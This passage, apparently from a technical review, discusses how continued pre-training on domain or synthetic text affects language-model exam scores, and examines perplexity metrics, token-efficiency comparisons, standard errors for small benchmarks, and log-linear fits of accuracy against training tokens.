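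The exams were recent Brazilian tests for lawyers, doctors and accountants. For each question, the researchers computed the perplexity 1/P, where P is the probability the model gave to the correct letter. They averaged this over all questions instead of counting correct answers. The average improves when P rises from 0.1 to 0.3, even if another letter remains more likely and accuracy stays the same. But it gives great weight to confident mistakes, since a question with P = 0.01 adds 100 to the sum and one with P = 0.5 adds only 2.

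At every size, the specialist models had lower perplexity on exams in their own field than the general model trained on the full corpus. The gap seemed to widen with model size in medicine and accounting but showed no clear trend in law. The general models did better on Portuguese exams in other subjects, so better-quality text alone does not explain the specialists' advantage.

Malaquias Junior and colleagues also compared how many tokens each model needed to reach its own lowest perplexity on the legal exams. At 1.5 billion parameters, the general model needed 1.6 times as many tokens as the specialist, and at 14 billion it needed 4.3 times as many. They conclude that specialization becomes more efficient as models grow.

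| Model size | Tokens to the legal model's best result | Passes through the legal text | Tokens to the general model's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 33.6 billion | 4 | about 54 billion |
| 14 billion | 12.6 billion | 1.5 | about 54 billion |

The last two columns, calculated from the published figures, suggest another reading. The general models reached their best results at about the same point, near the end of training, so the ratio rose only because the larger legal model stopped improving sooner. That model may have learned faster, or it may have begun to overfit the repeated text sooner, as larger models did in Chai and Xiong's experiments. Runs with enough legal text to avoid repetition could distinguish between the two explanations.

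The 14-billion-parameter model did not improve further on the exams over the remaining 46 billion legal tokens. The exact point where it stopped improving is uncertain, because the researchers used the exam results to choose each model's best checkpoint. They tested only four model sizes, so they describe their trends as evidence rather than a formal scaling law.

### How many questions a test needs

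The accounting exams contain 199 questions in total, according to the study's list of tests, although its text gives 299. A test of that size is too small to show a gradual trend in accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n questions, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 200 questions and an accuracy of 70 percent, this is

√(0.7 × 0.3/200) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points.

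A 95 percent interval extends about 6.4 points on either side. A one-point gain is two more correct answers, less than a third of the standard error. Liu and colleagues reported an average lead of about one point for selected medical text, although averaging over ten benchmarks reduces the error.

Giving two models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because only the questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference. If a test of 200 questions has 20 of these, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.1/200), or 2.2 points. If each doubling of D2 truly adds one point, the total gain after four doublings would be 4 points, still less than two standard errors. Detecting a one-point gain at that level of disagreement would take about 4,000 questions.

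Accuracy near chance is even less informative. When fitting their law, Krajewski and colleagues left out scores less than 5 points above chance because those scores varied too much.

### Fitting scores to tokens of continued pre-training

*Reuse, Don't Retrain* (2024) gives benchmark results for continued pre-training at three token budgets. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

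| New tokens D2 | MMLU | Average accuracy | MMLU gain per doubling | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.3 | 48.9 | | |
| 100 billion | 63.0 | 55.0 | | |
| 300 billion | 63.8 | 56.1 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 1 trillion | 65.3 | 56.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The paper suggests that the average gain slowed because the longer runs mainly reused documents from pre-training. But the gain on MMLU grew from one interval to the next, so these few points do not establish a general slowdown.

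Scores follow D2 more closely in work on teaching a model the contents of a small set of documents. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. Continued pre-training on the documents themselves lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on questions about them. The team then had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens about how the people, places and ideas in each document relate to one another. Training on this text raised accuracy from 39.5 to 56.2 percent, and the score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token count.

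Their mathematical model implies that this trend must end. It treats learning as memorizing relations, some of which turn up often in the synthetic text and others rarely:

accuracy = p + c × (1 − sum over k of μ_k × (1 − a_k)^t).

Here p is the starting accuracy, t is the amount of synthetic text, and μ_k is the share of relations that the model learns at rate a_k. Accuracy first rises in proportion to t, then with the logarithm of t, and finally levels off at p + c, once the model has learned everything that follows from the documents.

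*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) fitted accuracy directly to the logarithm of D2 on the same documents, training Llama 3.1 8B on up to 700 million synthetic tokens. Accuracy levelled off with four existing ways of writing the text. With an equal mix of rewritten documents and explained answers to questions, it kept rising by a similar amount each time the tokens doubled, and reached 67.0 percent. Writing each document around a particular question made the slope steeper and raised accuracy to 68.2 percent. The original model scored 65.3 percent when a search system supplied relevant passages. Whether more tokens still helped therefore depended on how the text was written, even with the same base model, source documents and token count.

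They also fitted curves for four Qwen3 models, using up to 88 million tokens, or roughly 50 times the original text. According to these curves, the 14-billion-parameter model would need 102 times the original text to match the search system, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model 813 times. Those forecasts extrapolate to about 2 and 16 times the largest amount tested and don't account for the plateau that Yang's model predicts.

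The main test has 4,609 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points, so it can show a trend that a 200-question exam could not. Han and colleagues' financial test has only 150 questions and a standard error of about 4 points. They averaged eight answers to each question, which reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not the uncertainty from having so few questions.
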